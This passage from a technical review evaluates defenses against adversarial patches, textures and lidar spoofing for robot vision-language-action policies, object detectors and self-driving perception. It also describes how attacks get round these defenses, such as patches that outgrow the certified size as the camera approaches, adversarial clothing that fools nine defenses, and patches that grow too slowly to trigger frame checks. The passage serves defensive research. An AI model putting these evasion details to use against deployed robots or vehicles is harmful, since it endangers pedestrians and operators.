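The robot therefore always acts on a partly covered image, even when nobody is attacking. PatchCleanser also masks clean images, but it only has to label them, and it can often do so correctly with some detail missing. A robot may need to see the hidden part to place its gripper accurately.

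### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

As in PatchCleanser's proof, the attacked and clean images are identical once some mask j hides the patch. If the defense certifies anchor i, that anchor has passed the check with every second mask, including j. The robot's action therefore lies within τ(Qᵢⱼ + ε) of the action computed with masks i and j together, which the patch cannot affect.

Like PatchCleanser's guarantee, this one holds against an adaptive attacker. It applies separately at every query, so it still holds if the attacker changes the patch during the run. It assumes, however, that the attacker does not tamper with the readings from the arm's joints.

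The theorem does not guarantee that the patch-free action is a good one. Two masks may hide the bottle, and the model may then predict, with high confidence, a reach to the wrong place. This problem can be serious. In the traffic-sign experiments, an ordinarily trained classifier was rarely correct under every pair of masks.

*CertVLA* adds a condition called dual-mask rollout correctness to get from consistent actions to a completed task. The robot must succeed in every run where all its actions stay within the tolerance of actions computed from patch-free images with two masks applied. Trials can support this condition but cannot prove it, because the number of possible runs is unlimited. An attacker could also push each action in the same harmful direction while staying within the tolerance. An error of one millimeter per step becomes ten centimeters after 100 steps if the robot never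 corrects it. The robot will often correct such errors from later images, but the proof does not guarantee this.

The certificate also depends on the attack that occurs. PatchCleanser's test on a clean image shows that no permitted patch can change the label, but a certified run under one patch doesn't certify the same task under another. A different patch might make a query fail its checks and force the robot to use an uncertified action. The certified success rates below are therefore not lower bounds on success under the worst possible patch.

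A stricter test that required every anchor to pass all its checks on a clean image could provide some of this missing protection. If an image passed this test, no permitted patch could prevent its certification, because the anchor whose mask hides the patch would give the same results with or without the attack. CertVLA calibrates its threshold for the weaker requirement that at least one anchor passes.

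### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The simulated tests used the four LIBERO task suites, with published patch attacks and adversarial textures on objects. The table gives average success across the suites. "Certified" means the robot completed the task and every query passed.

| Model | Patch: completed | Patch: certified | Texture: completed | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
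| OpenVLA, retrained on double-masked images | 94% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The result for OpenVLA-OFT under patch attack is impressive, since Lu and colleagues' patch had reduced a version of that model to 5.75% success. The benefit for π0 is doubtful. Lu and colleagues found that undefended π0 still completed 86% of tasks with their patch in view, slightly more than the 83.5% it completed here with the defense. The newer evaluation also includes another patch attack, and the two evaluations may differ in other ways, but the masks may have hurt π0's performance as much as they helped it.

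Success rates also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the suite that tests spatial relations, π0 completed 82% of tasks under patch attack, but only 36% with a certificate. OpenVLA-OFT completed only 40% of the long tasks under a texture attack. A mask that removes a texture has to hide the whole textured object, which is a problem if the robot needs to pick it up.

The published attacks were not designed to defeat this defense. The theorem still limits what an adaptive attacker can do in a certified run, but an attack designed to make the checks fail could lower the completion rates.

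The calibration makes the certified rates harder to interpret. The main results use α = 0.5, which guarantees only that at least half of clean episodes are accepted. If no calibration scores are tied, conformal calibration also implies that not many more than half should pass. Yet at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's attacked episodes passed. The test episodes may have differed systematically from the calibration episodes, or many scores may have been tied. Either explanation would make α a poor guide to how often the system rejects clean episodes.

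CertVLA's physical test used π0.5 on one arm of a two-armed Piper robot, with ten trials of a pick-and-place task in each condition. The robot completed nine trials without an attack, four with a patch, and six with the patch and the defense. Three of those six successes had a certificate. The gain of two trials in ten is weak evidence that the defense helps, because a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about two times in three if the defense had no effect.

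The main results don't report how often the robot succeeds with the defense on and no patch present, so readers can't tell how many of the four remaining failures on the real arm were caused by the patch rather than the masks. In simulation, larger masks lowered success for both models tested, more for OpenVLA-OFT than for π0. This suggests that the defense also lowers performance when there is no patch, at least for some models.

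### The number of model calls

With eight mask positions along each axis, the set contains 64 masks. If the first anchor passes, the defense needs 65 predictions, one for the anchor and 64 for the second masks. In the worst case, it tries all 64 anchors and nearly completes the checks for each one, which takes about 64 × 65 = 4,160 predictions. The published procedure also starts with one prediction on the unmasked image.

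Some of this work is redundant. If all masks use the same fill color, applying mask 3 and then mask 8 gives the same image as applying them in the opposite order. Saving the results would reduce the worst case to 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 different images.

*CertVLA* doesn't report running times in its main results. If each prediction took a tenth of a second and the computer handled them one at a time, a certified query would take at least 6.5 seconds, and almost seven minutes in the worst case. Processing many images together would help, but each prediction takes a lot of computation because OpenVLA has seven billion parameters. A robot arm can sometimes wait between action chunks, but a car that needs ten decisions a second would require at least 650 predictions per second. An attacker could raise that number by making anchors fail late in their checks.

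### A patch grows as the camera approaches

A certificate limits the patch's size in pixels, but an attacker chooses its size in meters. For a patch that faces the camera, the width in the image is

width in pixels = f · w / d

where w is the patch's real width, d is its distance from the camera and f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. With f = 1,000, a patch half a meter wide spans 10 pixels at 50 meters, 50 pixels at 10 meters and 100 pixels at 5 meters.

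If the certificate covers patches up to 50 pixels wide, it stops applying once the car is within 10 meters of this patch. How much that matters depends on speed. With hard braking at 7 meters per second squared, and ignoring reaction time, a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 meters to stop. It therefore has to start braking for an obstacle beside the patch when the patch is only 36 pixels wide and the certificate still applies. At 30 km/h the car needs only 5 meters, so it can still make a harmful decision when the patch is already twice the certified width.

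Cameras on a robot's wrist get much closer to objects. With a focal length of 200 pixels, a sticker 5 centimeters wide spans 20 pixels at half a meter and 100 pixels at 10 centimeters. In one set of CertVLA's simulated tests, the limit was 38 pixels. This sticker would exceed that limit at 26 centimeters, as the gripper approaches its target.

The defense cannot detect whether the patch has become too large. If it has, part of the patch may remain visible under every pair of masks, and all the masked predictions may agree on the attacker's action. The query would then pass the defense's checks and receive an invalid certificate. The same can happen with two patches far enough apart that no single mask hides both.

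A designer can prevent this failure by calculating the pixel limit from the largest patch and the shortest distance that matter. But when the researchers kept the masks at 75 pixels and raised the certified patch size, both completed and certified success fell. Shrinking the image before it reaches the model shrinks the patch and the bottle or pedestrian by the same factor, so a mask that covers the patch still hides just as much of the scene.

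### Certificates on total reward

A robot can complete a task even after several imperfect actions, so it may be unnecessary to certify each one. In reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by giving it numerical rewards for good outcomes, the proof can instead cover the total reward for an episode. These methods formally model an attacker who changes what the policy observes but not the true state of the world.

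Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. The attacker can also add a disturbance at each step, but has a budget B for the whole episode. The budget limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, an amount called the L2 norm. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, it succeeds under any permitted attack with probability at least

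Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, the guaranteed success rate is 74% when B equals σ, 36% when B is twice σ, and 9% when B is three times σ. More noise makes the guarantee less sensitive to the attack, but it also makes the task harder and so lowers p.

The difficult part of the proof is handling an attacker who watches the robot and saves the budget for a critical moment. Kumar and colleagues show that, in calculating the bound, no such strategy is worse for the robot than spending the whole budget on the first observation. They also construct an artificial task in which the attacker achieves exactly this bound, so improving it requires knowing more about the task.

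Unlike CertVLA's success rates, this is a lower limit on the chance of success under every permitted attack. The policy needs no extra predictions while it operates, but the testers had to run 10,000 episodes beforehand to estimate p. That is easy in a simulator, but a real arm would need almost seven days of continuous operation at one minute per episode. The guarantee describes an average over many runs, so it cannot certify the run in progress.

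In two of the four simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and playing one round of the video game Pong, the protected policy's guaranteed score was higher than an undefended policy's measured score under attack. For a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, the guarantee became useless. The formula allows for a task in which one early disturbance ruins all later rewards, but in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next round. A robot that sorts one item after another would probably face the same problem.

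Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, give the attacker a separate L2 limit, ε, at each of the H steps. One of their bounds concerns percentiles of the total reward. The p-th percentile under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

If ε is a tenth of σ and the episode has 100 steps, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the attack-free rewards. With 400 steps, the guarantee falls to about the 2nd percentile. Keeping the same guarantee over a longer task therefore requires more noise or a weaker attacker.

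The same framework can certify single actions. It averages the policy's estimated value for each action over many noisy copies of the observation, then calculates how large a disturbance must be before another action could score higher than the best one. To bound the total reward, it searches through every sequence of actions that a permitted attack could cause and takes the lowest result. This search gives tighter bounds but works only in a deterministic environment with a fixed list of actions, which excludes most real robots.

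Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods. Policies for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, were much easier to certify than policies for Pong, where the search gave a useful bound only for small attacks. On Freeway, more noise steadily improved the bounds for policies trained with explicit robustness objectives, but barely changed them for policies with ordinary training.

A high average reward can still hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore bound a risk-sensitive score:

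(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0

where R is the total reward and E is the average over runs. For small β this is roughly the mean reward minus |β|/2 times the variance, so a policy loses score if its results vary widely. Their method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which bounds the mean reward directly by optimization. Both replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search, and the worst result in the larger set gives a safe lower bound.

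Li and colleagues found that training a policy to avoid risk usually raised its certified score, especially for larger attacks. Their machine-maintenance example suggests that this happens because a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the reading is less likely to change its decision. Too much caution lowered the certified score again because the policy repaired machines that were still in good condition. In the Lunar Lander simulation, the certified score rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

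Their derivation assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first state. For the L1 and L2 limits in their experiments, the result by Kumar and colleagues supports this simplification. But the method is stated for a wider family of limits, and under some of these an attacker can do more by spreading the disturbance over many steps, so those cases would need a separate proof.

### Why these budgets do not fit patches

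Reward certificates work best when the attacker makes small changes, but a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount. In a color image, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values. If values range from 0 to 1 and the patch changes each of its values by 0.5, the L2 norm of the change is √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43. Over 100 images, the L2 norm of the combined change is about 433.

To keep B/σ at 1, the policy would need noise with a standard deviation of 433 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would completely obscure the picture. At a more realistic σ of 0.5, B/σ for the same patch is 866, and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero.

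Masks can remove a patch of any color or contrast, but they give no guarantee against a faint disturbance spread across the whole image. Reward certificates are better suited to a few numerical readings, such as position and speed, if some other check limits how far a forged reading can be from the true value.

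## How well do methods that find and erase patches work?

Methods that find and erase patches can restore most of an object detector's accuracy, and in one simulated test they raised a robot's success rate from zero to just over half. These results come from patches designed without the defense in mind. Attackers who took defenses into account have defeated many of these methods. Some methods survived testing, but the tests were too limited to show that they would withstand a determined attacker.

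### Finding and repairing a patch

Unlike certified masking, these methods have to find the patch first, so they depend on some feature that sets it apart from the rest of the picture.

Early patches looked like colorful noise and were full of abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), from 2019, measures these changes across the image and suppresses the regions where they are largest.

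Jedi, from 2023, uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels in a small window are:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels with shade k. With 16 possible shades, a blank wall has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window in which all shades are equally common has 4 bits. Jedi marks windows with high entropy, uses a neural network to complete the patch's outline, and fills the area in to match its surroundings, a repair called inpainting.

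*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relies on two other properties of patches. A patch has little to do with the scene around it, so the pixels beside it reveal little about the pixels inside it (their mutual information is low). The attacker also made the patch separately from the photograph, so its image quality differs from that of its surroundings, and compressing the picture again changes the two by different amounts. PAD measures both properties, combines the results into a heat map, matches the map to outlines from a general segmentation model, and paints the matching areas black.

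Small patches barely affect statistics computed over a whole image. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (APEX), presented by Wang, Ni and colleagues at USENIX Security 2026, therefore searches smaller crops. It runs the object detector with a very low confidence threshold of 0.1 and crops the image around every faint detection. In each crop, it looks for low mutual information in a blurred copy and for abrupt edges in the original, then inpaints the suspicious area. This works only if the detector still faintly detects the object that the attack is meant to hide.

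*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) redraws the whole image before deciding what to replace. It divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells. A diffusion model, which generates realistic images, redraws the black cells from the white ones and then the white cells from the black ones. DisPatch compares the result with the original, sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed, and replaces the group that changed more. The sorting always produces two groups, so DisPatch alters part of every image, even those without a patch.

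A defense can also train a network to recognize patches, as Segment and Complete (SAC) did in 2022, but the network can miss patches unlike those it was trained on. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) retrained SAC on two kinds of attack and measured its F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. SAC scored 0.83 out of 1 on those two kinds of attack and 0.04 on other kinds.

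### Results with patches made in advance

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defenses against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors. Without a defense, average precision was 30.7 out of 100. This score falls when a detector misses people or reports false ones. PAD raised it to 76.1, LGS to 71.6 and Jedi to 58.9. PAD needed about 30 seconds per image.

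In Ma and colleagues' own comparison on three detectors, DisPatch raised the score under attack from 68.6 to 89.3, slightly above PAD's 87.2. On clean images, the score was 95.1 with DisPatch and 93.9 without it. One detector missed a person wearing a printed patch 12 inches square in 80% to 100% of frames without a defense and in 17% to 26% with DisPatch. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.4 meters. Ma and colleagues recommend it mainly for recorded or nearly live surveillance video.

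A defense's success also depends on how it repairs the patched area. When Ma and colleagues tested patches that create false objects, PAD found and blacked out the patches in their example photographs, but two detectors then reported the black areas as objects. Across the whole test, untargeted attacks succeeded in 42.4% of cases without a defense, 33.8% with PAD and 24.8% with DisPatch.

### Why smooth and natural-looking patches are harder to find

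An attacker can remove many of these cues without knowing which defense is in use. Attacks on detectors commonly penalize differences between neighboring pixels, which makes the patch smoother. This lowers the gradients that LGS measures and can lower the entropy that Jedi measures. Other attacks use image generators to produce patches that resemble a dog or a cartoon. These patches have about as much texture as a printed T-shirt, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag ordinary printed shirts.

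Wang and colleagues measured how often defenses found a patch, counting it as found when the defense's mask and the patch overlapped by more than half of their combined area. Jedi found a conventional noisy patch 48.2% of the time, PAD 68.9% and APEX 82.4%. For a natural-looking patch called LAP, the rates fell to 5.7%, 40.0% and 62.3%. APEX's rate fell the least, probably because its edge map can still detect the patch's border when the inside looks ordinary.

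These rates understate how well Jedi protects a detector. It raised one detector's average precision under the LAP attack from 18.9 to 56.3, although it properly outlined almost none of the patches. Covering or blurring part of a patch may be enough to disrupt its pattern. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that the defense best at locating patches did not protect the detector best.

Zheng and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches are hard to defend against because their distribution differs from that of the patches the defenses were built for, not because they lack fine detail, as is usually thought. Training existing defenses on a more varied collection of patches improved average precision by about 15 points, which is good evidence for this explanation in defenses that learn from examples. But LGS measures only pixel differences, so a smooth patch must weaken it whatever the training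 data.

More sensitive searches for patches also erase more harmless objects. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes these errors to defenses that don't account for what the picture shows. It proposes a method that analyzes each suspicious area before filling it in. For a robot, wrongly erasing a label or bottle can be as damaging as a patch.

### RECLAIM: using the robot's own responses

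*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a defense for vision-language-action models that needs no retraining and no second model. It makes small trial edits to the camera image and keeps those that reduce the patch's influence on the policy.

The search starts from attention, the weights that show which parts of an image contribute most to the network's summary of it. Patches attract attention, and they tend to hold it. For each small square of the image, RECLAIM keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the attention and computes

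S = μ / (σ + ε)

where ε again prevents division by zero. Squares with strong, steady attention score highest.

The robot's arm and gripper attract attention for legitimate reasons, so RECLAIM lowers the scores of the squares they cover. It calculates where the arm appears in the image from the joint angles and the camera's known position. It then subtracts the lowest score from every square's score and multiplies each result by exp(−γG), where G runs from 0 (no arm) to 1 (fully covered by the arm). The tests used γ = 1, so a fully covered square keeps 37% of its score. Up to five of the highest-scoring regions go on to the next stage.

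RECLAIM then tries nine edits on each region, including gray fill, blur, median filtering and inpainting, and runs the policy on the edited images. An edit qualifies only if it draws attention away from the region and the policy's predictions remain usable. A different kind of edit to the same region must also leave attention over the rest of the scene similarly distributed. RECLAIM ranks the qualifying edits by

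J = r + 0.3 · ΔH / (s + |ΔH|)

Here r is the fraction of a region's attention that the edit removes, ΔH is the drop in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and s is the normal size of such changes. If an edit cuts a region's attention from 30% of the total to 6%, r is 0.8. The uncertainty term can add at most 0.3, a sensible limit because a policy can be confident and wrong. If no edit qualifies, the policy receives the original image.

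This full search runs only once every 20 control steps. Between searches, RECLAIM keeps the chosen edit unless the arm moves into the region or the predicted actions become unusable. It also stores up to three recent regions for 120 steps and tests their edits again at the next search.

Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator with 50-by-50-pixel patches. Their main attack, UADA, maximizes the error in the robot's actions.

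| Task suite | No patch, no defense | No patch, RECLAIM | UADA, no defense | UADA, PAD | UADA, RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85% | 85% | 0% | 26.7% | 38.3% |
| Object | 80% | 85% | 0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Goal | 60% | 70% | 0% | 56.7% | 65.0% |
| Long | 50% | 30% | 0% | 18.3% | 38.3% |
| All | 68.75% | 67.5% | 0% | 40.8% | 52.9% |

APEX was tested only on the Object and Goal suites, where it averaged 47.5%, compared with 59.2% for PAD and 67.5% for RECLAIM. APEX had generally protected object detectors better than PAD, so results on detectors are a poor guide to which defense will help a robot.

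The defense needed both the trial edits and the reuse of edits to work well. When Zhu and colleagues filled every suspicious region with gray instead, success under attack was only 7.1%. When they repeated the search at every step instead of reusing edits, it was 4.2%, probably because the edits kept moving and often missed the patch. Removing the correction for the arm lowered success by 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

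Without a patch in view, RECLAIM lowered the overall success rate only from 68.75% to 67.5%, but success on long tasks fell from 50% to 30%. Each suite had only 20 runs without a patch, so that fall means four more failures. But in tests with harmless gray or scrambled patches in view, with 60 runs per suite, RECLAIM lowered success on long tasks by 25 points for both kinds of patch. Across all four suites, it lowered success by 8 to 9 points. A robot in an ordinary room with pictures on the wall may have a loss closer to 8 or 9 points than to the roughly one point lost in an unaltered scene.

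RECLAIM takes 549 milliseconds per control step on average, compared with 265 for the undefended policy, 2,420 for PAD and 6,264 for APEX. PAD was timed with a rewritten calculation that gives the same output much faster than the original code. Most of RECLAIM's steps take 263 milliseconds, but each full search takes 5.9 seconds. That pause is acceptable in a simulator or for an arm sorting objects on a still table. It is too long for an arm at a moving conveyor or for a car, which would travel 81 meters during the search at 50 km/h.

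With the same settings, RECLAIM raised success to between 38% and 55% under three other attacks. On NORA, another VLA, it raised success under UADA only from 37.1% to 40.1%, so the benefit may depend heavily on the model.

Zhu and colleagues generated all the patches in advance, without taking RECLAIM into account, and placed them in the background. An adaptive attacker would design a patch that disturbs the robot's actions while attracting less attention, or put it where the correction for the arm makes it less suspicious. Nobody has shown that such a patch would work, but the results are no evidence that it would fail.

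### One set of clothes against nine defenses

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, suspected that defenses seemed to work partly because researchers had tested them on small patches. They first tested Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which limits unusually strong signals inside the network. FNC helped against patches of the usual size, even adaptive ones designed to defeat it. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide, FNC no longer helped against adaptive patches, but it still looked effective against patches designed for the undefended detector.

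A board that large is hard to carry unnoticed, so the researchers turned to clothing. They rendered a clothed 3D figure against hundreds of backgrounds and optimized the pattern on its clothes to hide the figure from Faster R-CNN, a common object detector. During the optimization they varied the viewing conditions and shifted the pattern slightly, because real clothes don't sit exactly like rendered ones. They then printed the pattern on fabric and had it sewn into a shirt and trousers.

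Two actors wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no reasonably placed box around the person with a confidence above 0.5. The researchers optimized one set of clothes against the undefended detector alone and another against three versions at once: undefended, protected by FNC, and trained on attacks (adversarial training).

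| Defense | Frames hidden, clothes made for the undefended detector | Frames hidden, clothes made for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |

The jointly optimized clothes hid the actors in at least 64.8% of frames against each of the nine defenses in the study. The rate was more than 80% against every defense when the clothes were seen from the front. The rate against SAC was identical to the rate with no defense, so SAC probably erased nothing that affected detection.

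The clothes were not optimized against LGS or Jedi, but they still defeated both. Testing only the clothes made for the undefended detector would have suggested that LGS blocks most attacks. Clothes optimized directly against LGS might do even better than 82.8%.

The study involved two people and used one detector architecture in the physical tests. It didn't test PAD, DisPatch, APEX or RECLAIM. The clothes also cover far more of the body than the patches the defenses were built to remove. The failures still matter, because a pedestrian detector has to cope with whatever people wear. In the digital tests, SAC lowered average precision from 88.5 to 48.5 even when the clothes had harmless random patterns.

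### Adaptive tests of DisPatch and randomized patches

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defenses, though complex or random defenses were relatively robust. DisPatch is both complex and random because it uses a diffusion model that generates slightly different images each time. Randomness can obscure the gradient an attacker uses, so such a defense needs especially careful testing.

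Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker that tried both to hide people and to make the patch look the same after the diffusion model redrew it, so that DisPatch would leave it in place. The two goals conflicted. With the lowest weight they tried for the second goal, the patch was much less effective at hiding people, and the undefended detector's average precision under attack rose from 49.8 to 76.1. With DisPatch on, precision was 90.8, slightly higher than the 90.3 under the original attack.

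The attack was probably a poor one, since it did worse with more information. A patch can change during the redrawing and still succeed if it fools the detector in the final, repaired image, but the attack didn't optimize for that directly. The test also covered only one detector and did not include clothing. It provides little evidence that DisPatch would withstand a stronger adaptive attack.

Feng and colleagues ran a more demanding test. Their defense detects attacks by adding patches of its own to the image, without erasing anything. A "canary" is a picture, for example of a zebra, that the detector recognizes in a clean scene but misses near an adversarial patch. A "woodpecker" is a pattern that makes a hidden person detectable again. The defense places these patches near faint detections and raises an alarm if the detector misses the canary or finds a new person.

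The researchers spent weeks of computing time optimizing adversarial patches against this defense on 488 images. The attack evaded detection in 338 images when the defense used one canary in a fixed position, and in 228 when it used one fixed woodpecker. It succeeded in none of the images when the defense chose randomly among a few canaries or woodpeckers.

The reported zero must mean that no patch beat every option at once, because an attacker could still succeed on some single attempts. The random woodpecker defense had only two options, left and right. Patches prepared for the left position alone worked in 47% of images when the woodpecker was always there, so they would evade the random defense in about 23% of single attempts. In a video, choosing the position at random for each frame would, within a few frames, expose a patch that beats only one position.

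Checking more frames also raises the chance of a false alarm. The woodpecker wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean images, and the canary and woodpecker together flagged 5.5%. If errors were independent, ten clean frames would produce at least one false alarm 13% of the time with the woodpecker and 43% of the time with both. Checking ten frames would take roughly one second, at about 0.1 seconds per image.

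The defense also has to find a faint detection before it can place anything. When Feng and colleagues tried to suppress these faint detections too, the average patch had to grow from 22% of the target's area to 105%, which they considered impractical. Adversarial clothes cover much of the body without looking like a held-up board, but nobody has reported testing them against this defense.

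## Can inconsistency between video frames reveal an attack?

Comparing video frames can reveal an attack that abruptly changes what a machine detects. It often misses an attack whose false reading stays steady or moves like a real object, and a printed patch can produce such a reading for several seconds. Some frame-comparison checks caught more than 95% of attacks in their designers' tests, but one of them caught 2.8% when other researchers adapted an attack to it.

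A temporal consistency check tests whether successive frames or object tracks agree with each other and with plausible motion. It doesn't require a description of what a patch looks like. A car ten meters ahead can't vanish in half a second, so if the detector suddenly stops reporting it, something has probably gone wrong. An alarm alone doesn't restore the missing detection, and how the controller should respond is a separate problem.

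### Comparing detections half a second apart

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes ADAV, a defense against patches that make a detector miss most of the objects in a scene. The detector in this study produces 25,200 candidate boxes per frame and reports only the most confident ones. ADAV computes the mean squared difference between this full output and the output from half a second earlier. If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV calculates how much each pixel contributed to it, paints over the small squares with unusually large contributions, and runs the detector again. It stores the repaired output to compare with later frames.

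Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos and on 100 copies with a digital patch that drifted across the picture and changed size. At full size, the patch covered about 10% of the image. ADAV flagged 95% of frames when the patch was more than 80% of its full width, but only 52% when it was smaller. Judging from the published accuracy and precision, it also flagged about 19% of clean frames.

These false alarms did little harm to detection because ADAV may find nothing to paint over in a clean frame. Average precision on clean video fell from 46 to 44 out of 100. Under attack it rose from 22 to 36, so ADAV recovered a little over half of the precision lost to the patch. The system processed 56 frames per second on clean video, compared with 63 for the undefended detector. Under attack, the system processed 20 frames per second.

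ADAV needs a clean reference output, and Mu assumes that the first half second of video is clean. If a patch is already in view when the car starts, the reference output contains the same error as the current one, so the two agree. The same happens half a second after a failed repair. Mu didn't test an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker might also try a patch whose effect grows so slowly as the car approaches that no half-second change is large enough to raise an alarm.

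*Weighted Average Precision* describes a related check that also accounts for the tracker, the program that links detections of the same object across frames.

### False alarms at ten checks a second

Mu's scores can be used to work out what a threshold would do. The score averages 46.9, with a standard deviation of 4.7, when one of the two frames contains a patch. For two clean frames it averages 25.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Suppose that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 36:

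(36 − 46.9) / 4.7 ≈ −2.3, so about 1% of attacked frames score too low to raise an alarm.

(36 − 25.5) / 6.2 ≈ 1.7, so about 4.5% of clean frames raise a false alarm.

At ten checks a second, this gives a false alarm every 2.2 seconds on average. A threshold of 40 would reduce the false alarm rate to 1%, or one every ten seconds, but would miss 7% of attacked frames.

ADAV's measured error rates are higher than the calculation suggests. It misses 5% of attacks even when the patches are large, and its false alarm rate is 19%. The real scores must overlap more than the two normal curves do, probably because patch sizes and traffic scenes vary so much.

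A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the system reacts. The table shows the effect at ten checks a second, assuming the checks are independent. The last two columns give the chance that the first checks after the patch appears all raise alarms, up to the required number. If they don't, later checks can still detect the patch while it stays in view.

| Alarms required in a row | Average wait for a false alarm, 4.5% rate | Average wait for a false alarm, 19% rate | Large patch caught at once | Small patch caught at once |
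|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 95% | 52% |
| 3 | 19 minutes | 18 seconds | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 158 hours | 8 minutes | 77% | 4% |

Waiting for five alarms instead of one also takes another 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 meters.

The estimated waiting times for false alarms are too long because neighboring frames are not independent. Suppose a bus pulls away and reveals a row of parked cars. For the next half second, ADAV compares the new view with one from before the bus moved, so all five checks may raise an alarm. A single harmless event could then satisfy the five-alarm rule.

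### Does an object move like its label?

A patch may make a detector label a pedestrian as a car, but the pedestrian still moves like one on foot. The detector and the tracker traditionally produce an object's label and its track independently, so an attack on the label may leave the track unchanged. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether the two match. It uses a small neural network to predict the type of object from the movement and shape of its last ten bounding boxes, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

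Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) report in *FlyTrap* that PercepGuard, in its original evaluation on driving scenes, caught 99% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. If the 5% applies to each check, a car that checks one tracked object ten times a second would average one false alarm every two seconds. With twenty objects, it would average ten a second.

VOGUES, a later defense by Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), also analyzes the parts of an object. For a person, it estimates body and limb positions. In the version that Xie and colleagues tested, VOGUES raises an alarm if the tracker's box overlaps too little with a box from a separate detector, or if the sequence of poses doesn't look like human movement. An attacker therefore has to keep the tracker, the detector and the pose estimator consistent. In the original evaluation, VOGUES had a reported detection rate of 98.4%.

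VOGUES also has trouble with ordinary objects that cover part of the body, which any check for pedestrians has to handle. Xie and colleagues found that VOGUES raised alarms 3.7% of the time when a person was in plain view and 66.3% of the time when the person held a harmless umbrella. The original version might do better, because they had to retrain the pose network, which its designers hadn't released, and adapt VOGUES to follow one object instead of several.

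### Comparing lidar objects with predicted motion

Spoofed lidar echoes can make a vehicle detect an object that isn't there. A real car usually comes into range gradually, while a fake one may appear a few meters ahead without having been in earlier frames. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, a check based on this difference.

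3D-TC2 uses a motion model that takes the last 20 lidar scans, about one second of data, and predicts what should now occupy each cell of a grid seen from above. It then places each newly detected box on the same grid and finds the most common prediction inside the box. If the detector reports a car where most cells should be empty road, 3D-TC2 flags the car as a possible forgery.

You et al. inserted one fake object into each of 362 recorded lidar scans, about eight meters in front of the vehicle, and tested two object detectors. The last column of the table shows how well the motion model's predictions matched the boxes around nearby objects when there was no attack.

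| Object | Fakes caught, PointPillars detector | Fakes caught, SECOND detector | Cells with the right prediction, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% | 85% to 86% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% | 56% to 58% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% | 1% to 3% |

3D-TC2 works well for cars but catches only about half of fake pedestrians. Its 95% detection rate for fake cyclists is misleading because its motion model almost never predicts a cyclist where there is one, so it would probably reject most real cyclists too.

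You et al. don't report a separate false alarm rate. Their combined score for recognizing fake and genuine cars is about 92%, compared with 98% for fake cars alone, which suggests that the check rejected genuine cars more often than it missed fake ones. Some of these errors could be dangerous, because a child who runs out from behind a parked van also has no history in the lidar data, and a controller that ignored every object without a history would ignore the child. You et al. recommend that the vehicle still put avoiding a collision first.

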